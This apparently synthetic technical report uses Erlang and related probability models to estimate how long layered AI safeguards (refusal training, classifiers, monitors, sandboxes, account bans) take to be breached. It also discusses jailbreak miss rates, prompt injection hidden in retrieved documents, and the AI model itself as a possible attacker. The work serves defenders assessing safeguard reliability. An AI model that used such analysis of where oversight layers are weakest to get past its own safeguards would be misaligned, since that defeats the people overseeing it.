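# Erlang models of the time to breach layered AI safeguards, and where their assumptions fail

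## Layered safeguards, breaches and random waiting times

Companies that release powerful AI models surround them with several safeguards, so that an attacker who defeats one runs into the next. An Erlang model estimates how long such a set of safeguards will last. It treats the time each safeguard takes to fail as random, adds these times, and calculates the probability that the last safeguard has fallen by a given day. The model is named after the Erlang distribution, which describes the sum of several random waiting times of the same kind. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the distribution for telephone traffic in the early twentieth century. The model for AI safeguards comes from reliability engineers, who use it for machines with spare parts, and from computer security researchers, who have applied the same mathematics of failure times to break-ins.

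In this report, a layer is one safeguard that must fail before harm can occur, and it fails when an attacker finds a way past it. A breach is the moment when the last of the k layers fails. If someone talks a model out of a refusal but a filter blocks the answer, one layer has failed but no breach has occurred. The attacker is usually a person, but can also be the AI model itself, acting outside its instructions.

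### Defence in depth

Stacking safeguards is called defence in depth. The strategy began with armies. A defender with several lines, one behind the other, can lose the front line and still hold, and the attacker spends time and strength on each. Nuclear engineers adopted the term for reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it as a design with multiple independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

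Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, started from that definition and found the same idea in other high-risk fields, often under another name. Chemical plants use layer of protection analysis. Aviation uses the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens in the rare case that the holes line up. Computer security uses the term defence in depth itself, alongside several rival schemes. They argue that in all these fields failure has severe consequences, the systems have too many interacting parts for anyone to track, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

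Their opening case is the January 1961 accident in which an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. Of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, held. A single accident defeated three of the four layers, which is much worse than one would expect if they were independent. The case can still be read as a success for depth, since three layers would not have been enough.

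### The layers around a deployed AI model

A request to an AI model usually meets the layers of safeguards in the following order. Access rules determine who may use the model and which of its abilities they get. A classifier, usually a smaller AI system that detects dangerous material, screens the request. The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, and another classifier screens its answer. When the model works as an agent, running programs or using websites, restrictions on its tools and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) limit what it can affect. The slower layers come afterwards. Monitoring software searches for patterns of misuse across an account's conversations, human reviewers examine what the software flags, and the company bans accounts.

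Expert bodies recommend this arrangement and developers say they use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails the others can still prevent harm. Almost every technical safeguard it lists has a weakness. Content filters are very effective against accidental harm but vulnerable to some attacks. Human overseers tend to trust the machine too much and are often too slow. Sandboxes don't work for tasks that require the system to act on the outside world. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had already explained that developers use multiple safeguards because individual techniques have limitations. The experts also extend the idea beyond the AI system, for instance to controls on the materials needed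 for a biological attack, and they caution that layering may do less against diffuse, society-wide risks than against accidents and misuse.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which preceded the release of a model with exceptional hacking ability, describes three layers against misuse: training the model to refuse, running classifiers, and detecting and disrupting threats after the fact. OpenAI also planned to have the model refuse more kinds of request from accounts it judged to be higher-risk, and to open the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers first. Separate monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds human review and investigations to the tools the company uses after launch. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, groups the company's measures from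 research to public release under the heading of defence in depth.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the same term for the safeguards on the company's Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic says that no single safeguard is perfect, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully proof against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards, so the case for safety has to rest on the combination. Google (2026) likewise describes filters outside the model as additional layers of protection.

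There is little doubt that the industry relies on layering, but it is much less clear how long the layers delay a breach. Neither *Path to Astra* nor *Redeploying Fable 5* estimates the time to a breach. Their figures are percentages of requests refused or blocked, and converting these to a number of days takes some probability theory.

### One layer and its waiting time

Take a single layer under steady attack and call the time until it fails T. Nobody can predict T exactly, but one can attach probabilities to it. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the layer is still standing at time t:

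S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The hazard, h(t), is the chance of failure per unit of time at the moment t, given that the layer has not failed before then. In symbols it is the speed at which S is falling, divided by what is left of S:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

The condition "given that it has not failed before" matters. Few people die at 105, because few live that long, but the hazard of death at that age is very high.

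The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Its constant value is the rate, λ (lambda). Suppose a layer has a rate of λ = 0.01 per day. On any day that begins with the layer standing, it has very nearly a 1% chance of failing. To find its chance of lasting t days, cut the period into n short pieces. The layer survives each piece with probability of about 1 − λt/n, and it must survive all of them, so the probabilities multiply to (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter this product approaches

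S(t) = e^(−λt)

which is the survival function of the exponential distribution. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, here 100 days.

For 30 days the formula gives e^(−0.3) = 0.74, so the layer has a 26% chance of failing within the month. This is less than 30 times the daily 1% because a layer that fails on day 5 cannot fail again on day 20. Within 365 days the chance is 97%. The mean time to failure is 100 days, but half of all such layers fail within 69 days and 63% fail within 100, because a minority that last very long raise the mean. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is also 100 days.

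A constant hazard has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Suppose the layer has already stood for 200 days. The probability that it lasts another t days is

P(T > 200 + t | T > 200) = e^(−λ(200 + t)) / e^(−200λ) = e^(−λt)

and the 200 days have cancelled out. The chance of failure in the next 30 days is still 26%, and the expected time remaining is still 100 days. Statisticians call such a distribution memoryless. The layer has neither worn out nor proved itself. Among continuous distributions only the exponential behaves this way, because the property requires S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t) for all s and t, and only exponential functions turn sums into products like that. Anyone who trusts a safeguard more because it has survived a year must therefore believe one of two things: that its hazard falls with time, or that its rate was uncertain to begin with and a quiet year is evidence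 that the rate is low.

Memorylessness is a reasonable assumption for blind trial and error, where every attempt has the same small chance of success and the attacker learns nothing from failure. After a thousand failed attempts, the next is no more likely to work than the first was. The assumption fits poorly when the attacker is working through a list of ideas or studies each refusal for clues.

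With more than one layer, the calculation also depends on whether the layers fail independently. Two failure times are independent if knowing when one layer failed doesn't help predict when the other will, and their probabilities can then be multiplied. If two attackers work on separate layers at the same time, and each layer has a 26% chance of failing in 30 days, independence makes the chance that both fail 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7%. If whatever defeats one layer always defeats the other too, the chance is 26% and the second layer adds no protection. The nuclear regulator and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both include independence in their definitions of defence in depth as a requirement for the designer, but a calculation that multiplies the probabilities assumes the finished layers meet that requirement, which somebody has to check.

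### Days, hours and attempts

Time in these formulas can be calendar time, hours of an attacker's effort or the number of attempts, as long as the hazard is constant on the chosen scale. Each scale suits a different question. Risk assessors in industry normally think in years. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an assessment needs a defined interval, typically one year, to keep its estimates consistent. When Anthropic describes successful jailbreaks of its classifiers as very costly and high-effort to produce, it is referring to the attacker's labour.

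Tests of AI safeguards mostly count attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts the share of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, that succeed within ten attempts. That share has been falling but remains relatively high. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests built from jailbreaks for hacking, against 59% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's refusal layer therefore had a miss probability, the chance of failing to stop a single attempt, of 8.5% on that test. If attempts were independent and had the same odds, an attacker would need about 12 on average to get past Astra's refusals, and between two and three for the older model. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would still have to get past the classifiers. The miss probability is still useful, but it doesn't measure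 how many days a breach would take.

Estimating how many days a safeguard will hold requires both its miss probability and the pace of attack. When the miss probability is small, a layer's breach rate per day is roughly that probability multiplied by the number of attempts per day. A layer that misses one attempt in 1,000, facing ten attempts a day, has a rate of 0.01 per day and lasts 100 days on average. The same layer facing 1,000 attempts a day lasts about one day. Account bans can be worth having even when they stop no individual request, because an attacker who must keep opening new accounts makes fewer attempts per day, so every other layer lasts more days.

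### Five premises

If an attacker faces four layers, each with a breach rate of 0.01 per day and so a mean breach time of 100 days, the Erlang model gives a short formula for the probability of breaching all four within 30 days or within 365. The formula depends on five assumptions.

1. Sequence. The attacker gets past the layers one after another, and work on the next begins only when the one before has failed. The period spent on one layer is a stage.
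2. No repair. A layer that has failed stays down. This is most believable for what reliability engineers call hidden failures, the kind that goes unnoticed in normal operation, like a flat spare tyre. It is least believable once somebody reports the hole. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.
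3. Constant rate. The layer under attack has the same hazard on the first day of its stage as on the hundredth, and λ is the same for all the layers.
4. Independence. How long one layer took to fail says nothing about how long the next will take. Goldsboro is the standing warning here.
5. Known rates. Somebody can supply the value of λ. The engineer writing for MIRI points out that assessors in established industries usually have years or decades of failure records to draw on, where the leading AI companies have benchmarks.

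## The Erlang distribution of the time to pass k layers

Under these five premises, the last layer fails on day T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ, where Tᵢ is the number of days the attacker spends on layer i. This sum follows the Erlang distribution, which we can derive by adding one layer at a time.

### From one layer to two

The derivation needs a density, f(t), which describes how likely failure is around a particular moment. The probability that a layer fails between t and a very short time later, t + dt, is f(t) dt. For a single layer

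f₁(t) = λe^(−λt)

which is the chance that the layer is still standing at t, multiplied by its hazard.

Now suppose that the second of two layers fails at time t. The first layer must have failed at some earlier moment s, which leaves t − s for the second. The density for that particular split is λe^(−λs) × λe^(−λ(t − s)). The two exponents add up to −λt whatever s is, so every way of dividing the time between the two layers is equally likely. Adding up all the splits from s = 0 to s = t gives

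f₂(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λs) · λe^(−λ(t − s)) ds = λ²t e^(−λt)

Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. The resulting density starts at zero because nobody can pass two layers instantly, whereas the density for one layer is highest at the start. Integrating the two-layer density gives the probability that both layers have failed by time t, which is 1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt). With λ = 0.01 per day, two layers have a 3.7% chance of failing within 30 days, compared with 26% for one.

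Computer security researchers combine attack times by the same rule. In *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks* (2014), Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues use attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps, and give each step a probability distribution for the time it takes. Where one step can begin only after another has succeeded, they convolve the two distributions. If an expert can supply only a mean time for a step, they use the exponential distribution with that mean, reasoning that it is the "most random" choice and so adds the fewest assumptions. That is a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that real attack times are exponential. They accept that realistic timing data are hard to get, and recommend the method mainly for asking what would happen if a step became slower or faster.

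### Any number of layers

A third layer needs one more convolution, of f₂ with f₁, and the result is λ³(t²/2)e^(−λt). Each further layer contributes another factor of λ and raises the power of t by one. For k layers the density is

fₖ(t) = λᵏ tᵏ⁻¹ e^(−λt) / (k − 1)!

where (k − 1)! means 1 × 2 × … × (k − 1).

A quicker derivation also gives the probability of a breach by a given day. If an attacker never ran out of layers and kept passing them at the rate λ, the successes would form a Poisson process. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define such a process by the gaps between events, which are independent and exponential, like the stages here. Let N(t) be the number of successes up to time t. With k real layers, a breach has happened by time t exactly when N(t) is at least k.

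To find the distribution of N(t), cut the period into m short slices, each with a chance of λt/m of containing a success. There are m(m − 1)…(m − n + 1)/n! ways to choose which n slices contain one. Multiply this by the probability of any one such pattern, let the slices shrink, and the product approaches

P(N(t) = n) = e^(−λt) (λt)ⁿ / n!

The attacker has failed to cause a breach if N(t) is 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to k − 1. Subtracting those cases from 1 leaves the distribution function, the probability of a breach by time t:

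F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!]

The density of the breach time at t is the probability that exactly k − 1 successes have come before t, e^(−λt)(λt)ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!, multiplied by λ, the rate at which the last layer then fails.

Each layer takes 1/λ on average, and means always add, so the mean time to a breach is k/λ. Variances add when the times are independent, and each layer has a variance of 1/λ², so the total variance is k/λ² and the standard deviation is √k/λ. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, 1/√k, which measures spread relative to size. The standard deviation equals the mean for one layer, is half the mean for four, and would be a tenth of it for a hundred. An attacker who is lucky at one layer is usually less lucky at another, so the total time becomes more predictable relative to its mean as layers are added.

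### Four layers of 100 days each

In the running example, k is 4 and λ is 0.01 per day, so the mean time to a breach is 400 days and the standard deviation is 200 days.

At 30 days λt is 0.3. The bracket in the formula is 1 + 0.3 + 0.045 + 0.0045 = 1.3495, and multiplying it by e^(−0.3) gives 0.99973, so the probability of a breach of all four layers within the month is about 0.027%, or one in 3,800. At 365 days λt is 3.65, the bracket is 19.42, and multiplying it by e^(−3.65) gives 0.505, so the probability of a breach within the year is 49.5%.

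Some of the protection in the first month comes from the longer mean, since four layers take four times as long to pass as one. Comparing the four layers with one very strong layer that also lasts 400 days on average, a rate of 0.0025 per day, isolates the effect of layering itself.

| Days | Breach of four layers (100 days each) | Breach of one layer (400 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.027% | 7.2% |
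| 100 | 1.9% | 22.1% |
| 200 | 14.3% | 39.3% |
| 365 | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| 600 | 84.9% | 77.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 91.8% |

At 30 days, the single layer is about 270 times as likely to have been breached as the four layers. At a year, it is only 1.2 times as likely. After about day 471, the four layers are more likely to have been breached. At 1,000 days, the single layer has an 8% chance of surviving, compared with 1% for the four. With the mean held fixed, layering mainly makes early breaches less likely, but it also makes very long survival less likely. This helps a defender who needs safeguards to hold for a few weeks but hurts one who needs them to hold for years.

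The hazard explains the pattern. Dividing the Erlang density by the survival function gives

h(t) = λ × [(λt)ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!] / [1 + λt + … + (λt)ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!]

The fraction that multiplies λ is the probability that the attacker has already reached the last layer, given that there has been no breach. The next success can cause a breach only if the attacker is at that layer. With more than one layer, the fraction starts at zero and rises towards 1, so the hazard rises from zero towards λ. In the example, the hazard is 0.003% per day at day 30 and 0.42% at day 365, and it never reaches its limit of 1%. The single layer has a constant hazard of 0.25% per day, which the four-layer hazard exceeds after about day 227.

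A set of layers is not memoryless, even though each layer is. Suppose that a year has passed without a breach and that nobody can see how many of the four layers have already failed. The expected time remaining has dropped from 400 days to 187, and the chance of a breach in the next 30 days is 12%, about 460 times the chance in the first 30. If the rates are known, a year without a breach raises the estimated risk, because the attacker has probably passed at least two of the four layers by then.

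### The early approximation

When λt is small, the sum in the distribution function can be replaced by something much simpler:

F(t) ≈ (λt)ᵏ / k!

A single layer under attack for the whole period would fail with a probability of about λt. For k layers, these probabilities multiply to (λt)ᵏ. But the layers must fail in sequence, and if their failure times fell at random within the period, only one of the k! possible orders would be the required one. The probability of passing all k layers is therefore about (λt)ᵏ/k!.

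Medical statisticians know this power law well. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (Webster, 2018) obtains it as the early form of the Armitage–Doll model, in which a cell becomes cancerous after a series of mutations, and applies the same mathematics to mechanical failures and disasters. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) traces the model to 1953 and reports that human cancers typically need six or seven such mutations, though some need only two, and that the predicted power law appears in the timing of the disease.

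The formula makes an extra safeguard layer look very valuable, because adding the k-th layer multiplies the risk by λt/k. In the 30-day example, the fourth layer multiplies the risk by 0.3/4, or 0.075, about a thirteenfold cut. A fifth layer with the same rate would cut it about seventeenfold further. The exact figures confirm these large reductions for the month, but over a year the same layers reduce the risk far less.

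| Layers | Mean time to breach | Breach within 30 days | Breach within 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 200 days | 3.7% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 300 days | 0.36% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 400 days | 0.027% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 500 days | 0.0016% | 30.3% |

The fourth layer lowers the annual risk by less than a third. Judging a safeguard by its effect on the first month's risk greatly overestimates its benefit if the attack lasts longer.

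Multiplying the first month's risk by twelve also underestimates the risk for the year. The model gives a 0.027% risk of a breach in the first 30 days and 49.5% over twelve months, whereas multiplying by twelve gives only about 0.3%. The multiplication assumes that every month starts with all four layers intact, but in the model the attacker keeps the progress made in earlier months. While the risk is still small, it approximately follows the power law, so doubling the time multiplies the risk by nearly 2ᵏ, which is 16 for four layers. The exact increase from 30 days to 60 is 12.6-fold, from 0.027% to 0.34%.

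The approximation always somewhat overestimates the probability because it leaves out the factor e^(−λt) in the density, which lowers the chance of a breach at every moment after the start. In the example it gives 0.3⁴/24, or 0.034%, against the exact 0.027%, an error of about a quarter. That hardly matters when the rates are rough guesses. But the formula is unusable once λt is no longer small, and for 365 days it gives an impossible probability of 740%.

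### Layers of unequal strength

There is no reason why a model's refusals, a classifier and a team of human reviewers should all have the same rate. If the rates are λ₁, λ₂, …, λₖ, the time to a breach follows the hypoexponential distribution, also known as the generalised Erlang. Webster gives its density for the case in which all the rates differ, crediting the solution to the cancer researcher Suresh Moolgavkar:

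f(t) = λ₁λ₂…λₖ × Σᵢ e^(−λᵢt) / Πⱼ≠ᵢ (λⱼ − λᵢ)

Here Σᵢ is a sum with one term for each layer, and Πⱼ≠ᵢ is a product over all the other layers. As the rates approach one another, this density converges to the Erlang density. The order of the layers doesn't affect the density, so in this model a company gains no time by putting its strongest layer first, although it may have other reasons to do so.

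The mean time to a breach is the sum of the separate means, 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λₖ. The early risk depends instead on the product of the rates:

F(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₖ × tᵏ / k!

The slowest layer dominates the sum. No single layer dominates the product, in which halving any of the rates has the same effect.

Four layers that last 10, 40, 100 and 250 days on average have a mean time to breach of 400 days, as in the running example. But their chance of a breach within 30 days is 0.16%, six times as high as with four equal layers averaging 100 days each. For a given total, the product of the mean times is largest when they are all equal, so equal layers give the best protection against an early breach.

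Suppose the company can now add ten days to the mean time of one layer. The overall mean becomes 410 days whichever layer it chooses, but the 30-day risk depends on the choice. Adding the ten days to the strongest layer reduces the risk by about 4%. Adding them to the weakest layer, which then has a mean time of 20 days instead of 10, reduces the risk by more than a third, from 0.16% to 0.10%.

If the company can double the time of any one layer, doubling the strongest is the best choice. It raises the mean to 650 days and halves the 30-day risk to 0.08%. Doubling the weakest reduces that risk less because 30 days is already long compared with the layer's mean of 10 days, so the early approximation no longer holds for it. The two doublings would reduce the risk about equally only over much shorter periods.

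The layer that most deserves attention can also depend on the deadline. Arnold and colleagues found this when they modelled Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They doubled the speed of one step at a time and recalculated the probability that the whole attack would succeed. Speeding up the infection of the control computer raised that probability most throughout, by 7.4% at 20 days and 17.6% at 40. At 20 days, intercepting signals came second, adding 3.2%, while collecting data added 2.5%. By day 60, collecting data added 16.3%, twice as much as intercepting signals. Several other steps made almost no difference at any point. The speeds were estimates, and the model contained alternative routes as well as sequences, so these percentages illustrate the method but are weak evidence about Stuxnet itself.

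### Hard steps

When a whole attack was quick, we can't tell which layer was weak from which one fell fastest. The reason became clear in a debate about the origin of human life.

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that evolution had to pass a number of hard steps before intelligent beings could appear. A step is hard if it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets would never complete the sequence. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, calculates that on the rare planet that does, the steps should be spread roughly evenly over the habitable period, with a gap of similar length between the last step and the end of the period. The steps' rates cancel out of the formula for each step's expected time.

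In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) illustrates the result with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the burglar nearly always runs out of time. In the rare cases where all five locks open within the hour, the first two take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours. The last two take 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other, and 0.24 hours are left over.

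The proof is short. Let t₁, …, tₖ be the times spent on the k layers, and T the window within which the attacker finished. The joint density of these times is the product of the separate exponential densities, λᵢe^(−λᵢtᵢ). If T is much shorter than every mean 1/λᵢ, all the exponential factors are close to 1, and the product is close to λ₁λ₂…λₖ, whatever the individual times. The rates determine how likely it is that the attacker finishes at all. Among the cases where that happens, every division of the window is about equally likely. A division has k + 1 parts, namely the k stages and the time left over, and nothing distinguishes one part from another. Each therefore has an average length of

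T / (k + 1)

The moment at which the r-th layer fails has the density

[k! / ((r − 1)! (k − r)!)] × tʳ⁻¹ (T − t)ᵏ⁻ʳ / Tᵏ

in which no rate appears, and its mean is rT/(k + 1). *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) gives this formula for planets and credits Hanson with first stressing the equal spacing.

In the running example, if a breach happens within 30 days, the attacker will have spent an average of 5.9 days on each layer, with 6.2 days left over. Equal layers would take equal times on average anyway, but the times are also nearly equal when the layers differ. Suppose that the layers last 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 days on average. The chance that all four fail within 30 days is then about one in three million. If they do, the attacker will have spent an average of 5.8 days on the weakest layer and 6.1 on the strongest, a 5% difference between layers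 whose strengths differ by a factor of 30.

The reason is a selection effect. The strongest layer usually holds for years, so the breaches completed within a month are only those in which every layer happened to fail unusually fast.

An early breach is therefore little evidence of which layer was weak. The time spent on each layer also varies widely. In the running example, each stage has a mean of six days and a standard deviation of about five, so an attacker may well have spent two days on one layer and twelve on another by chance. Attacks that stalled are better evidence. If 100 attackers got past the refusals and only two of them got past the classifier in the same amount of time, the classifier is clearly the stronger layer, but we could not have learned this from the timelines of the two successful attacks.

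The result still holds under several changes to the model. Hanson and colleagues show that a fixed delay shortens the window. An identity check that always takes ten days would leave 20 of the 30 days for the four layers. Because the early risk grows as the fourth power of the time available, the check would cut it to about a fifth of its original value. A layer that an attacker can try only once lowers the probability of success without affecting the timing of the other layers.

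Attackers can also choose between routes, which a model with a single fixed sequence omits. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson describes how the statistician David Aldous extended the equal-times result to branching paths, where several processes compete at each point and the first to succeed determines what comes next. In *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), Aldous concludes that the objection from branching "has no force", though he calls the theory about the origin of life highly speculative.

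A more serious challenge is that the steps may not have depended on luck at all. Daniel Mills and colleagues have argued that each step became possible only when conditions changed, such as when oxygen levels rose, and then happened fairly quickly. Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that this could be true of any particular step but doesn't explain why the steps were roughly evenly spaced. The rival explanation is easier to believe for AI safeguards, because an attacker may make no progress on a layer for weeks and then get through on the day a better tool comes out. The time spent on that layer would then depend mostly on the tool's release date.

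## Layers that fail in sequence, side by side, or on the same attempt

The Erlang model assumes that an attacker must breach each layer before starting on the next. Many four-layer systems work differently. Attackers may be able to work on all four layers at once, or they may need a single request that gets past all of them. People describe all three arrangements as layered defences, but their breach times are very different.

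### In sequence or side by side

Reliability engineers make this distinction for machines with spare parts. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, part of an engineering handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates parallel systems from standby systems. In a parallel system, all units run from the start, and the system survives as long as enough of them work. In a standby system, the spare stays off until it has to replace a failed unit, so in the usual model it doesn't age while it waits.

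NIST's *Gamma* explains that the Erlang distribution applies to standby systems. In its worked example, two units last 30 months each on average, and the chance that both have failed within 24 months is 19%. If both had been running from the start, the chance would be 30%.

A safeguard under attack is equivalent to a component that is running. Even a classifier that screens every message from the day of launch is on standby in the engineers' sense if nobody can look for its weaknesses until an earlier layer has failed.

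Now suppose that four attackers each take one layer of the running example and start on the same day. The breach comes when the last of them succeeds, so the breach time is the maximum of the four times instead of their sum. By time t all the layers must have failed, and if they fail independently the probabilities multiply:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−λt))ᵏ

When four layers are attacked side by side, the probability that all of them have been breached within 30 days is 0.259⁴, or 0.45%, which is 17 times the probability for layers attacked in sequence. Within 365 days it is 90%, compared with 49.5% in sequence.

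The mean takes a little more work. While all four layers stand, a failure somewhere comes at the rate 4λ, so the first takes 25 days on average. Exponential times are memoryless, which means the other three layers are still as good as new at that point. The next failure takes another 33 days, the one after that 50, and the last 100, for a total of 208 days. For k layers the mean is

(1/λ)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

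Attacking four layers at once, rather than in sequence, roughly halves the mean time to breach them all. Each further layer also adds less time. A fifth adds 20 days to the mean, compared with 100 in sequence, and ten layers attacked at once last only 293 days on average.

A breach is still unlikely early on, because four separate layers must fail. When λt is small, the risk is about (λt)ᵏ, which is k! times the Erlang figure because the layers can now fail in any order.

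*Notes on the sum and maximum of independent exponentially distributed random variables* (Bibinger, 2013) derives the densities of both the sum and the maximum when the rates differ. The four unequal layers from the previous section last 10, 40, 100 and 250 days on average. When they fail side by side, their mean time to a breach is 281 days, longer than the 208 days for four equal layers, because the 250-day layer usually outlasts the others. But their 30-day risk is 1.5%, which is higher than for the equal layers.

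### One request past every layer

When several filters screen the same request, an attacker who gets past the input classifier with one request and past the refusals with another has gained nothing, since a single request must beat them all. If layer i has the miss probability mᵢ, and the misses are independent, the whole chain misses an attempt with probability

m = m₁m₂…mₖ

Four layers that each miss 10% of attempts will together miss one in 10,000. At 100 attempts a day, the breach rate is 0.01 per day, so the mean time to a breach is 100 days. Every attempt has the same chance of getting through, so the breach time is exponential. The number of attempts strictly follows a geometric distribution, but the difference is negligible when m is this small. Together, the four layers behave like one layer of the running example.

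| Arrangement of four layers | Breach time | Mean | Within 30 days | Within 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, 100 days each | Sum of the four times | 400 days | 0.027% | 49.5% |
| Side by side, 100 days each | Longest of the four times | 208 days | 0.45% | 90.0% |
| Same attempt, 10% missed by each, 100 attempts a day | First attempt that all four miss | 100 days | 25.9% | 97.4% |

The table shows that filters give no safe early period, because the attacker has nothing to get through first and may succeed on the first day. It doesn't show that filters are weak, since the mean in the last row depends on the number of attempts. If the company limited the attacker to 25 attempts a day, the mean would rise to 400 days, the same as for layers in sequence, but the 30-day risk would still be 7.2%.

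Adding a fifth filter that misses 10% of attempts multiplies the mean time to breach by ten, whereas adding a fifth layer in sequence adds only that layer's 100 days.

Most calculations about layered AI safeguards multiply miss probabilities in this way, usually without mentioning time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which is mainly about whether safety techniques fail independently, multiplies assumed failure probabilities for a set of them and arrives at one chance in ten billion that all would fail simultaneously. The product alone doesn't show whether that is the chance per attempt or over the system's whole life. If it is per attempt, a million attempts a day would produce a breach after about 27 years on average, but if it covers the system's whole life, a breach is hardly worth worrying about.

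It also matters whether each layer can detect the attack at all. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) complain that everyone recommends layers but nobody calculates what each one is worth. They do so for an insurance company's assistant, using made-up detection rates. When a user openly tries to override the instructions, the model refuses 60% of attempts, the input classifier catches 70% and the output filter catches 50%, so 6% get through. When the instructions are hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves, the model alone misses 80%. The input classifier, which never sees the document, lowers this only to 76%, and the output filter lowers it to 42%. Reducing it to 4.2% requires restructuring the system so that a separate model with no permissions reads untrusted documents.

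In the same model, if the assistant retrieves a document that the user has no right to see, the refusals and both classifiers let it through every time, and only access control on the document itself stops it. The input and output filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests. All these percentages are illustrative, but the reasoning about what each layer can detect doesn't depend on them.

Even when every layer can see the attack, the chain's low miss rate depends largely on the layers failing independently. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework of guardrails for generative AI, proves that even without independence, the chain cannot miss more often than its best layer, because any attempt that gets past every layer must also get past that one. If each of four layers misses 10% of attempts, this guarantees only that the chain misses no more than 10%. At 100 attempts a day, the mean time to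 breach is 100 days if the layers fail independently, but the guaranteed mean without that assumption is only 2.4 hours. How close real filters come to either limit depends on the blind spots they share, which a later section covers.

### Attack trees

Attack trees, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999, can describe systems that mix these arrangements. The attacker's goal is the root, the basic steps are the leaves, and gates show how the steps combine. An AND gate requires all its inputs, so the time to pass it is the maximum of their times. An OR gate requires only one, so its time is the minimum. Arnold and colleagues added a SEQ gate for steps that must happen in order, and its time is the sum. A chain of filters on one request needs no gate if attempts come at a constant rate, because a single leaf with an exponentially distributed time can represent the whole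 chain.

Not everyone agreed that sequences needed their own gate. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) quotes the view that AND nodes always carry an implicit order, and replies that most of the literature contradicts it. The choice of gate affects the calculated attack time, but it is easy to overlook because, as *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021) points out, both gates give the same cost, required skill and probability of success.

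Arnold and colleagues illustrate the gates with a bank robbery. The robber has to break in, open the safe and escape, in that order, so a SEQ gate joins these three steps. The robber can open the safe by cutting it open or unlocking it, so an OR gate joins these two options. Unlocking it takes both a key and a combination, which the robber can look for at the same time, so an AND gate joins the two searches.

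The paper gives no unit of time, so this report assumes hours. On average, breaking in takes 1 hour and escaping takes 0.2 hours. Of the key and the combination, one takes 0.5 hours on average and the other takes 1 hour. All four times are exponentially distributed. Cutting the safe open takes 0.67 hours on average and has an Erlang distribution with two stages, each at a rate of 3 per hour.

The calculation starts at the leaves:

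1. AND: the robber has both the key and the combination after 1.17 hours on average. For two exponential times the mean of the maximum is 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ − 1/(λ₁ + λ₂), here 0.5 + 1 − 0.33.
2. OR: the safe is open after 0.51 hours on average, sooner than by either method alone, because the gang tries both and the faster one wins.
3. SEQ: the whole robbery takes 1 + 0.51 + 0.2 = 1.71 hours on average.

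To find the chance of success within an hour, Arnold and colleagues first treat the SEQ gate as an AND gate. They multiply the chances of breaking in (63%), opening the safe (91%) and escaping (99%) within an hour, and get 57%. This gives the robber a full hour for each step. Adding the times of the three steps instead gives about 28%. The paper also reports 57% for the sequential calculation, but that must be a mistake, because even if the safe were already open, the chance of breaking in and escaping within an hour would be only 54%. Their theorem that timed and untimed calculations agree covers only trees without SEQ gates. The mistake roughly doubles the robber's chances, and anyone who multiplies probabilities for steps that have to wait for one another could make the same one.

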